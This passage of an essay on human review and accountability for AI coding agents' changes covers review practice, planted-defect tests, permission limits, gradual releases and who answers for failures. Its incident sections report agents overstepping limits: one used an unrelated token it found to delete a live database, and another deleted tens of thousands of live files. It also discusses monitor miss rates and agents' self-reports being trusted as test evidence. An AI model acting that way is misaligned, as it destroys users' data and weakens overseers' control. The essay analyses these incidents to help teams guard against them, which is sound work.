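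### A procedure for reviewing agents' changes

A team can use the procedure below to apply these findings in its reviews. No study has tested it as a whole, and some of its steps rest only on opinion.

**The author explains the change and shows evidence before asking for review.** The author, not the agent, should write the explanation, which can be short. On the invented team, the author would write what should now happen to a failed refund, what must stay as it was, how they know, and what they are unsure about. The evidence should include test results from the pipeline. The reviewer can then ask a question, such as what happens if the bank pays but its reply gets lost. If the author has to ask the agent for the answer, they aren't ready for review.

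Some evidence supports giving reviewers good explanations. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* cites research in which projects were less likely to accept agents' pull requests when the description didn't match the code. It also cites a study in which authors who said what feedback they wanted got more engagement from reviewers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a link between agents' descriptions and how people review and merge the agents' changes. These findings are associations, and they concern acceptance and engagement rather than defects.

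The evidence for having authors check their own work first is mostly opinion. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 41% of respondents had used or seen a rule requiring this, and 27% ranked it among the two most helpful practices that didn't depend on AI review, more than for any other such practice. Giving reviewers more context about the author's intent came next: 36% had used or seen it, and 26% ranked it in their top two. Newman and colleagues caution that reports of helpfulness don't prove a practice is effective, and that authors who run an AI review may miss what a second person would see.

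**Changes stay small.** Newman and colleagues cite *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (MacLeod, Greiler and colleagues, 2019), a study of review at Microsoft before agents, for the advice to break up large changes. Data from Czerwonka and colleagues support this. The more files a review contained, the smaller the share of comments that authors found useful, with a noticeable drop from about 20 files. This is a correlation in work by people, and it doesn't provide a limit in lines. Still, survey respondents named size more often than anything else as what had got worse, and an agent can easily divide up its work. Each part keeps the risk tier of the whole task.

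**The reviewer starts from intent and design.** Before opening the code, the reviewer reads the request and writes down two or three ways the change could do harm. They look for those problems in the code before reading the automated reviewer's comments. For refunds, almost any reviewer would list "the customer gets paid twice", and checking for that leads straight to the reference numbers.

In the survey, 71% of reviewers said their reviews had already shifted towards higher-level concerns such as intent and design, and 14% disagreed. It is unknown whether they find more serious defects this way. Reading the AI's comments last has slightly better support, since Newman and colleagues cite studies suggesting that directing reviewers' attention can make them less able to find defects on their own. The drawback is that the reviewer may spend time on something the tool had already found.

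Reviewers also give more useful comments when they know the code. Developers at Microsoft found only 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. A team that sends all payment changes to the same two people will probably get better comments, though it will have trouble reviewing those changes when both are away.

**Review time counts as work.** An engineer whose manager counts only merged pull requests loses out by reviewing carefully. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that leaders assume AI can do a task in 40 minutes and don't count the time needed for review. In the survey, 16% put encouragement or incentives from management among the two most helpful practices, and 11% chose more people or hours. Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025), in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, surveyed 100 developers at five companies.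 The developers spent a median of about three hours a week on review, and 47% expected this to rise over the next five years, while 23% expected it to fall. All of this is opinion or forecast. The argument for the step is that the invented team will have its 30 hours for review only if its engineers don't have to take them from other work. The team should reserve those hours rather than reward the number of reviews, because rewarding the number would encourage quick approvals.

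**The team discusses some changes before any code exists.** This is becoming rarer. In the survey, 44% agreed that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. Some teams skip this early discussion on purpose. One engineering manager has his team submit the design and the code in a single pull request, because an agent can quickly produce a trial version to discuss. That works well for a new screen, but when the code moves money, reviewers find it hard to argue against a finished version that passes its tests.

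Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues in interviews that they planned with their agents because agreeing on a design at the start saved them from repairing code later. This was their own experience, and nobody compared defects with and without a plan. A team that approves a plan also has to check the code against it, or the team will be relying on the first shortcut above.

### Signs that review has become a formality

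Silent approvals are the easiest sign to count but they need careful reading. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, the median pull request in the study by Khelifi and colleagues had no comment on its code, whether an agent or a person had written it. Silence is therefore normal. It means more when it spreads to risky changes, or when it grows along with the workload, as it did at the company that set out to double its pull requests. The invented team could ask for one sentence with every approval of a payment change, saying what the reviewer checked. "I checked what happens when the bank never replies" takes ten seconds to write for someone who did it. (An AI tool could write the sentence too, so it is useful only among people who want the reviews to work.)

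A team can use the number of lines reviewed per minute to spot reviews that were too fast to have been careful. Suppose the refund change had 240 lines and the colleague approved it three minutes after opening it. That is 80 lines a minute, compared with 8 if the review had taken the half hour the team planned. The measure is rough, because a reviewer may have read the code in another program or left the page open during lunch. Very short times are therefore more informative than long ones, but a single short time is only a reason to ask the reviewer about it. The team can find a realistic pace by timing the careful reviews it already does on a random sample of merged changes.

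A long run of approvals is another sign that a reviewer may not be reading carefully. If careful reading finds a problem worth fixing in one change out of ten, a careful reviewer has only about a 0.2% chance of approving 60 changes in a row without requesting a fix (0.9^60 ≈ 0.002). The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, which the same sample can replace with a measured rate.

These signs show how people behave during a review, but not how many defects they catch. The research at Microsoft had the same gap. To measure how many defects reviewers catch, the team has to know how many there were to find.

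### Testing review with planted defects

The invented team picks 20 serious faults it has fixed before. It confirms that each one passes the automatic checks, since otherwise the test would measure the checks and not the reviewers. One engineer, who takes no part in the reviews, puts each fault into an ordinary-looking change and submits two a week for ten weeks. The pipeline blocks these changes from merging even if the reviewer approves them. A reviewer catches a fault only by pointing it out, so rejecting the change for its variable names doesn't count.

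The reviewers catch 9 of the 20 defects, or 45%. With so few defects, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from about 26% to 66% using the Wilson method, a standard one for small samples. The team can rule out that its reviewers catch nearly everything, but it can't tell whether they catch a third or a half.

That is often enough for a decision. The earlier calculation for the refund code assumed that a $50 review catches 30% of serious defects, which saves $120 on average. At 45% it would save $180, and at the ends of the interval $104 or $264. The review is worth doing in every case because it saves more than the $50 it costs.

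The test is much worse at showing change over time. If the reviewers caught 7 out of 20 next year, the drop could easily be due to chance. The team would need about 160 planted defects each time to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 45% to 30%.

Knowing which kinds of defects reviewers miss may be more useful than knowing how many they miss. Suppose ten of the planted faults were single-line slips and the other ten broke unwritten requirements. If reviewers caught seven of the slips and two of the others, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. That would be a good reason to discuss requirements before agents write the code instead of telling reviewers to try harder, though it wouldn't prove that reviewers are worse at catching the second kind.

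The result also depends on which defects the team plants. As in the test of the automatic checks, old defects may be easier to find than those still in the code, and a reviewer may remember them. If a few people do most of the reviews, the 20 results aren't independent and the interval should be wider. People who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than usual, which would make the result higher than it would be in an ordinary week. But if the team always plants a few defects, reviewers may keep reading that carefully. Those who used to meet one serious defect a week would now meet three, so they would have less reason to expect that every change is fine.

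### The cost and fairness of planted defects

Twenty reviews of half an hour take 10 hours. If each fault also takes an hour to prepare, the test takes 30 hours, as much as the team spends on review in a week. The team can manage this by spreading the test over ten weeks, and it can reuse the old faults it already has for testing its automatic checks. The worst possible outcome is that a planted fault reaches the live system. A team that doesn't fully trust its block on merging should run the test on a separate copy of the code, in sessions that everybody knows about. Reviewers will be more alert in those sessions, so the team should treat the result as the best its reviewers can do.

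The test also deceives colleagues, who spend time on changes that were never meant to be merged. They should agree to it beforehand, without knowing when it will happen. They should also learn whether a change contained a planted defect soon after reviewing it, while they still remember it. The planted changes shouldn't carry the name of a colleague who hasn't agreed, because reviewers may think less of the supposed author. In open-source projects, an outsider who plants defects takes time from volunteers who never consented, so only the maintainers should decide to run such a test.

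The results can't reliably rank individual engineers, though managers will be tempted to use them that way. With 20 defects split among ten engineers, each sees only two. Someone who catches 45% of defects will miss both 30% of the time, so about three of the ten would catch nothing even if all ten were equally good. The team should therefore publish only the combined result and keep it out of decisions about pay and promotion. Even a reliable individual score wouldn't show whether a hurried reviewer deserves blame, since the same engineer might catch far more with 30 minutes per change than with 18.

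## Limiting what an agent can do and making its actions reversible

Even a reviewer who catches every defect sees a change only after the agent has written it. While working, the agent also runs commands, reads files and calls other services, and some of these actions leave no trace in the code. An agent that can get a password for the live system can do damage before anyone opens the pull request.

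Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't. The sample isn't representative, and many of these quick approvals were probably for harmless commands.

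### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database in about nine seconds. The agent was part of the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the data at Railway, a hosting provider. Cursor was separate from both Anthropic and Railway, but press accounts confuse the companies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes Cursor as belonging to Railway, while Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates it. PocketOS's founder and Railway have each published an account, and these are better sources, though each side had reasons to blame the other.

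In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. To do so it needed a token, a string of characters that gives a program access, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage its web addresses. The agent used it to delete the volume holding the live database with a single request, and Railway didn't ask for confirmation.

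The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane rightly concludes that a model may not follow written instructions, so other systems have to enforce the limits. He also published the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the token and the request are enough to show how the deletion was possible.

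Crane writes that every Railway token has full access. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one project or one environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the project tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. A token for managing the live system's web addresses might therefore still have been able to delete the live data.

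They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed they had been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Both men say Railway restored the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

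PocketOS had little reason to expect that. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee told another customer that deleted volumes had a 48-hour grace period but that the company otherwise kept no automatic backups of them.

A shared token can cause this kind of accident without an AI agent. In *Help! prod project accidentally deleted*, aqlong reported that a test system's clean-up routine had used the same token as the live system. The routine deleted the live project because it wasn't on the test system's list of active projects.

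### The 48,218 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his live files in 103 seconds. The press accounts all rely on his post, which he has since deleted, so the evidence is much weaker than for PocketOS.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a user gave the agent 11 repair jobs on software that analyses stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 junctions (Windows folders that point to another folder), which led to the live files.

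The agent wrote a script to delete the old copy. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the script was supposed to avoid symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but Windows treats junctions differently. The script followed the junctions into the live folders and deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. It also destroyed the project's Git history, the record of earlier versions, which was in the same set of folders. The developer had no copy elsewhere and admitted he hadn't been using GitHub properly, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

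Agents from other companies have made similar mistakes. In July, Willison quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a restricted area that a program can't reach outside. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering 13 tools. The loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover from the harm. People are more likely to report serious losses than trivial ones, so the share among all such accidents is probably lower.

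### Which measures would have helped

The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the access its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that organisations rarely achieve this, and that agents often choose a tool with more access than they need. Companies usually give people access by role because resetting each person's permissions for every task would be impractical. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can set an agent's permissions for each task, because the task arrives as text. An agent can't misuse a credential it was never issued, however capable it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that access should change with the task, and that any increase should require explicit authorisation.

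The table applies this principle and four other ordinary engineering measures to the two cases.

| Measure | PocketOS database | 48,218 files |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for test and live systems | Prevents the deletion, if the agent can't find the live credential | Prevents it, if the agent's user account can't change live files |
| Least access for the task | Prevents it, if the token can only manage web addresses | Prevents it, if the agent can write only to the test copy |
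| Backups that the same credential can't reach | Doesn't prevent it, but limits the loss to data since the last backup | Same, for example with a copy on GitHub |
| Delayed deletion | Allows Crane to undo it that afternoon | Allows recovery, if the script has to use a recycle bin |
| A second person's approval | Very likely prevents it, since nobody wanted a volume deleted | May not, since the request would be to clear an old test copy |

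In the file case, a second person would have had to know about the junctions to see the danger. Limits on access don't depend on anyone noticing the danger, so they are the better protection in that case.

Every measure in the table can fail if the agent can get around it. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but that didn't help once the agent found a token that also worked on the live system. A credential that allows an agent to delete data must not also allow it to shorten the delay or empty the recycle bin. Requiring the user to type "DELETE" in a box offers little protection when an agent can type the word. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message or email.

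Before the incident, Railway waited 48 hours to carry out deletions that customers made on its website, but carried out deletions requested by a program immediately. It then extended the delay to both. Keeping the data for two more days is a very small burden compared with losing a database.

In the invented team, none of these limits on the agent would have stopped the double refunds, because the agent never touched the live system. But the team can also limit what the refund code itself is able to do. If the bank refuses to return more than a customer originally paid, a second full refund fails, whatever mistakes the code contains. (A half refund could still go out twice.)

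### Asking each time or setting limits in advance

Many coding agents ask before they run a command or change a file. Permission prompts need little preparation, and the person who answers may know something that no rule covers. Crane would presumably have said no if the agent had asked before deleting the volume.

The main drawback of permission prompts is that frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that they accept 97%. These high rates don't prove that people approve without reading, because most commands are harmless.

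Anthropic's test with planted commands is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

People also can't judge what a prompt doesn't show. Zhong, Liao and colleagues give the example of an ordinary command to build a program. If the project uses a malicious package, the build can secretly read the user's private keys, but the prompt shows only the familiar command.

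Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Some of these rejections are probably about taste rather than danger. Still, a team may get more judgement from its engineers by asking them a few important questions than by asking them about every command.

Frequent permission prompts stop people from leaving a large task to run, so some Claude Code users switched off all the checks. *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as Anthropic's reason for offering auto mode. By this summer, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions. It sees those actions and the user's messages but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The second model blocked 89% of planted commands, and in August Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

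The comparison probably makes auto mode look better than it is. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a live database. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while real ones can be ambiguous. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as consent. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

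Limits set in advance still apply when a reviewer is tired or an agent misreads consent. If an agent's access token doesn't allow it to delete a volume, every attempt to delete one with that token will fail. But someone has to predict what access each task needs, and a mistake can block useful work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that stopped agents from running tests or building programs. Some tools then offer to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off. Even when a sandbox works, an agent can still damage the files inside it.

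Users can also weaken approval prompts over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button reduces interruptions by quietly expanding what the agent can do without asking.

A team should therefore rely mainly on limits, let agents work freely within them, and save prompts for actions that nobody can undo. If an agent on the invented team takes 400 actions during a task and two of them are irreversible, the engineer answers two prompts instead of 400. This approach also fits what developers told Wu and colleagues, who asked what would make them give agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

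Making more actions reversible further reduces the number of prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. A system like this could have saved the 48,218 files if it had covered the live folders, but not the PocketOS database, which was on Railway's servers.

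### Releasing a change gradually

A team can also limit the harm from a faulty change after merging it. In a gradual release, the new version handles a small share of requests while the old version handles the rest, and the team switches back if it sees a problem.

Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests an hour, and a new version fails on 1 in 1,000 of them. If the team sends the new version 1% of requests for half an hour, it handles 500. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, so the team will probably see no failures. If the team sends it 10%, it handles 5,000 requests and the chance rises to over 99%. On average, five of those requests would fail, compared with 50 in the same half hour if the team had sent it every request.

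Sending 1% of requests to the new version for five hours also gives it 5,000 requests, with the same chance of a failure and the same average number of failures. The team gets an answer sooner at 10%, but a fault does less damage at 1% if the team is slow to react. In an hour's delay, the fault would affect about ten more requests at 10% and about one more at 1%.

This calculation assumes that the team recognises failures. If the old version sometimes fails too, a single failure is weak evidence against the new one, and the team has to compare the two versions' failure rates. The refund fault in the invented example would not have appeared as a failure, because a second payment to the same customer looks like a successful retry.

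A gradual release would still have limited the damage. Suppose the service makes 1,000 refunds a day, and for one in 500 the bank pays but its reply gets lost. If nobody notices for a week, the service would pay about 14 customers twice after a full release, but only one or two after a release to 10% of refunds. With so few people affected, it might take longer for someone to complain, so the team should compare the bank's payments each day with the refunds that shops requested instead of waiting for complaints.

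### What reversing the code does not undo

Once the team in this invented example finds the fault, it can restore the old refund code within minutes. That prevents new double refunds, but customers still have the extra money. The company has to find out who was paid twice, compensate the shops, and decide whether to ask the customers for the money back.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action reversible if the system that took it can restore the previous state without outside help. A change to the team's own database usually qualifies, provided the team has kept the old data. Sending an email, posting in public, deleting a file from storage that someone else controls and leaking a secret do not qualify. After a leak, the team can replace a stolen password, but it can't take back customer data that a stranger has copied.

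Restoring data from a backup can also make it inconsistent with data in other systems. When Crane first restored his three-month-old backup, his newest customers disappeared from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Agent software often can't undo its outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that undoing these effects was even rarer than restoring an agent's stored facts or repairing a half-finished task.

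Postponing an irreversible step is often easier than repairing its effects, and Railway now postpones deletions. The invented team could hold every repeated refund attempt until the bank confirms whether it paid the first one. Some customers would wait a day longer for their money, but the team could cancel a mistaken payment before it went out. The team should put any action it can neither delay nor undo in the strictest risk tier.

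## Naming the person who answers for each decision

A limit at the bank would have reduced the invented team's losses, but the shops would still want somebody to explain the duplicate refunds. Several people and an agent contributed to the change, and the agent can't answer for it. If the company waits until after a loss to decide who answers, it will probably pick the colleague who clicked "Approve", because her name is on the merge. Whether that is fair depends on what she could have known and done.

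### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because that person can predict and control it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Matthias argued that makers and operators lose this ability when a machine learns while it operates, since its behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither of them chose. If nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm, nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. The model inside a coding agent typically stays the same during use, but the people using it have a similar difficulty because they can't tell in advance what code it will write.

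Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate four things that can go missing:

- Culpability: somebody suffers harm and nobody deserves blame for it.
- Moral accountability: the people involved can't explain their own part, as when the engineer who requested the refund change doesn't know why the code creates new reference numbers.
- Public accountability: citizens can't get an explanation from the officials who used the system. The invented team would face this only if, say, a city paid refunds through its service.
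- Active responsibility: people don't see it as their job to prevent the harm, or aren't able to. Nobody on the invented team thought it was their job to ask about lost replies.

A team has the most control over active responsibility, because it can assign jobs before anything goes wrong. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) propose writing these jobs into a system's requirements, including where a person must use their judgement and how they can override a decision. In a small comparison with a standard method, experts gave the resulting documents higher average scores on six of seven quality measures. However, most participants were students, and nobody has tried the method on a real industrial project.

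Blame can also fall on someone who doesn't deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of its cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions suddenly had to take over. Much of the later discussion was about the pilots' mistakes. A code reviewer who sees one serious defect in fifty changes also gets little practice, and she is just as easy to identify after a failure.

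*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how everyone on a software team can follow the procedure and still leave nobody in a position to answer for a decision. In the paper's terms, a person has authority over a decision if they have the formal right to make it and the organisation recognises it as theirs. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can understand what the change does and how it could fail well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when someone has merged or released a change but no one had both authority and capacity.

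This happens when agents produce changes much faster than people can verify them. The reviewer still has the authority to approve changes but can no longer verify them herself, so she approves them because the automatic checks passed. After an incident, she refers to those checks, some of which may rest only on the agent's own report. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a program that searches the agent's output for the words "tests: pass" and treats them as proof that the tests ran. Investigators can trace the decision all the way back without finding a person who both made it and understood it.

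Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data and don't estimate how far agents must outpace reviewers before a vacuum appears. Their claim that review then stops working altogether, rather than getting gradually worse, seems too strong, since a reviewer with 18 minutes instead of 30 will still catch something. They also expect extra automatic checks to widen the vacuum, because hurried reviewers will look at the results instead of the code. This is plausible, but the checks also catch faults, so a team could ship more reliable software each year while fewer of its people can explain any of it.

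A vacuum also requires that reviewers keep approving changes. If they were free to refuse, changes they didn't understand would pile up unmerged. Romanchuk and Bondar therefore assume that the organisation favours throughput over careful verification. But somebody set that priority, and may have had both the authority to set it and the capacity to foresee the consequences.

### What the people who deploy agents can answer for

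The main reply to Matthias is, similarly, that nobody has to use a machine whose behaviour they can't predict, so a person who chooses to use one can answer for that choice. Johnson (2015) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on what people decide about responsibility, not on how complex the technology is.

The reply works well for harm that people can predict in total but not case by case. Suppose one in 200 of the invented team's changes has a serious defect that gets past every check. Nobody can tell which changes those will be, but at 100 changes a week the head of engineering can expect about 26 such defects a year. She can explain why she accepted that number and what she did to reduce it.

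But in the first months with a new agent, nobody has the records to estimate the rate. She can then explain only why she went ahead without knowing it and how she limited the possible damage.

The reply is also hard to apply to particular events. When the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database, nobody had chosen that step or had much reason to expect it. Even if nobody can answer for the agent's decision, people can answer for the choices that allowed it. Someone at PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and someone at Railway had decided that a program could delete a volume immediately.

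Finally, a company also needs people who can answer for individual decisions, because a general choice doesn't explain a particular loss. A shop that asks why its customer received two refunds won't learn much from hearing that the company accepts 26 defects a year. And if one executive answers for all 5,200 changes a year, nobody will expect her to know about any particular one.

### What counts as control

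The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted a human to stay in control but few said what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, tracking and tracing, for people to remain in control of a machine that acts by itself.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The invented team had a good reason not to pay a refund twice, and the lost reply was relevant to that reason. The retry code responded to neither, so the team didn't control it in this sense, even though a person had approved it.

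Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for what it does. That person doesn't need to be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a collision, but he can still be held responsible for it because he decided to drink before driving. A manager who set an impossible pace in January can be held responsible for a review that nobody had time to do in June.

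On this account, control doesn't depend on whether someone clicks a button. If the bank refuses to refund more than a customer paid, the system responds to the team's reason even when nobody is watching. But the two conditions are too abstract for a team to use in deciding whether a particular reviewer had enough control over a particular merge to answer for it.

### A four-part test

A team can get a more practical test by asking what knowledge and control require on an ordinary working day. A person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had:

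- the authority to refuse
- the information to judge the change, including what it is for and what must stay the same
- enough time to use that information
- no penalty for saying no

To answer for a decision, a person needs authority to control the outcome, information that gives them a chance to foresee it, and time to read that information. Penalties can keep people from using authority they formally have. For example, an engineer may have the right to reject a change but know that people who reject changes don't get promoted.

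The team can check each part against evidence. It can look up whether a reviewer has ever rejected a payment change, how long she had between the review request and the deadline, and whether she could open the bank's documentation. To check for penalties, it can ask what happened to the last person who delayed a release, counting consequences such as a smaller bonus but not a colleague's annoyance.

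The test depends on what the person had available, whether or not they used it. An engineer who has a free afternoon but skims the code for three minutes passes, so it is fair to hold her accountable for the merge, and she has to explain why she skimmed. Someone who fails the test should still tell investigators what they saw and did, but shouldn't bear the consequences of the decision.

Everybody could claim to have had no time to judge a change. The team can reduce this problem by asking people to say so when they make the decision, before anyone knows how it turned out. If an engineer says then that she can't judge a change, her manager has to decide whether to wait, find another reviewer or go ahead anyway, and the manager answers for that decision. The engineer answers for keeping quiet if she could have spoken up without a penalty.

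### Comparing the candidates

The person who instructed the agent chose to use one, wrote the request and knows best what it was for. They can also decline to submit the result. *A Research Roadmap for Augmenting Software Engineering Processes and Software Products* (Amalfitano, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) predicts that by 2030 the software developer's role will have become directing agents. If so, the instructor may often be the only person who follows a task from start to finish. But instructors may not know the code, and they are poor judges of their own work. When an event starts the agent automatically, the closest equivalent to an instructor is whoever set up the automation, perhaps months earlier.

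The reviewer is a natural choice to answer for a change because she is usually the last person who can stop it, and she has the code in front of her. But she is also a convenient person to blame for failures she had limited control over, since she didn't write the request, choose the agent or decide how many changes would arrive that day.

An owner of the payment code would probably have known what the reference numbers were for. Owners also stay with the code after everyone else moves on to other tasks. But an owner who hasn't seen a change can't fairly answer for its merge, and one who has to see every change will delay the team. Owners are better suited to answer for lasting decisions, such as which files belong in the strictest risk tier and which tests must exist.

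The executive who approved the arrangement can see its total costs and benefits and can switch it off. Making that executive answerable fits one of the three options Romanchuk and Bondar describe, in which someone answers for the results of many changes together instead of for each one. The other two are to produce only as many changes as people can verify, or to let automated systems deploy changes and treat the consequences as the organisation's liability. They concede that the last option formalises the responsibility vacuum instead of filling it. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, defends the company's rule against human review, so people at least know whom to question. That is clearer than an arrangement in which everyone approves changes without reading them, though it doesn't show that the rule is wise.

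An executive usually approves such a system once, based on a summary, but the agents and the code change afterward. Her approval should therefore expire, for example after six months or when the team switches to a new model.

The tool's maker can change the agent's behavior for every customer, and it probably knows better than any customer how often the agent fails. It can answer for its claims and its defaults, such as whether an agent can merge its own work. But nobody at the maker knows about the invented team's reference numbers or could have refused the merge, so the maker fails the test for that decision.

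### The case for holding managers to account for the pace

Managers who set throughput targets are easy to overlook because their names don't appear on any pull request. At the company that set out to double its pull requests, the chief technology officer set the goal. Many more changes went without a human comment, though no reviewer had decided that they should. The chief technology officer was in a much better position than any reviewer to change the goal or ask for figures on review.

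Managers often benefit from speed too. If only reviewers answer for faults, a manager can take credit for the extra output while the reviewers take the criticism for the extra faults. A manager who knows she will have to explain the pace has a reason to count the review hours before she sets it.

There are good arguments against holding the manager who set the target responsible. Setting a target doesn't itself introduce faults into the code. She may never have asked anyone to skip a review, and engineers who hide rushed approvals withhold information she needs. If she answered for every fault, her engineers would also have less reason to be careful.

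For these reasons, the manager shouldn't answer for each merge, but she should still answer for the pace. Anyone who asks the invented team for 100 careful reviews a week can work out that it doesn't have enough hours. But if the chief executive would dismiss her for lowering the target, she fails the test herself, and he has to answer for the pace.

### Rules that require a name

A team can adopt the rule that an agent may do a task only if a named human is accountable for it. OWASP comes close to this by requiring every change to have a human owner. If an agent starts automatically, the person who maintains the automation is accountable. When an engineer leaves the company, someone else has to become accountable for her agents' tasks or stop them.

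However, requiring a name for each decision does little if people only type one in. Suppose an engineer has ten hours a week to review agents' work and needs 45 minutes per task to understand the result well enough to explain it. She can answer for 13 tasks a week. If her name is on 30, the company has set her up to take the blame for failures in 17 tasks she had no time to understand.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a similar rule. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify, among other things, that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding this line and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, from the same documentation, tells people not to submit anything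 they can't understand and defend, and allows maintainers to reject such work without a detailed review. Maintainers had agreed at their 2025 summit that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

The kernel project has been less firm about disclosure. For Linux 7.0, the project asked contributors in its documentation to name the agent and model in an "Assisted-by" line. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that this October's Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the line. The current policy no longer includes the request. Only about 10% of changes in the latest development cycle carried the line, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use AI models. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, argued that contributors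 need to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use. The developer Laurent Pinchart objected that a rule lets people know what the project expects, even if some ignore it.

Pinchart has a point, but a submitter can answer for a change without saying which tool wrote it. AI tools can even help someone pass the information part of the test. According to Linux Stans, Torvalds used them this autumn to understand a reported bug in code too obscure for him to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and found three more that dated from 2013, so he didn't have to rely on the model's explanation alone.

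Debian took longer to decide. *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions* (Brockmeier, 2026) reported in March that the project's debate had mostly subsided without a decision. Debian voted in August for a text that leaves responsibility with the contributor, as the kernel's policy does.

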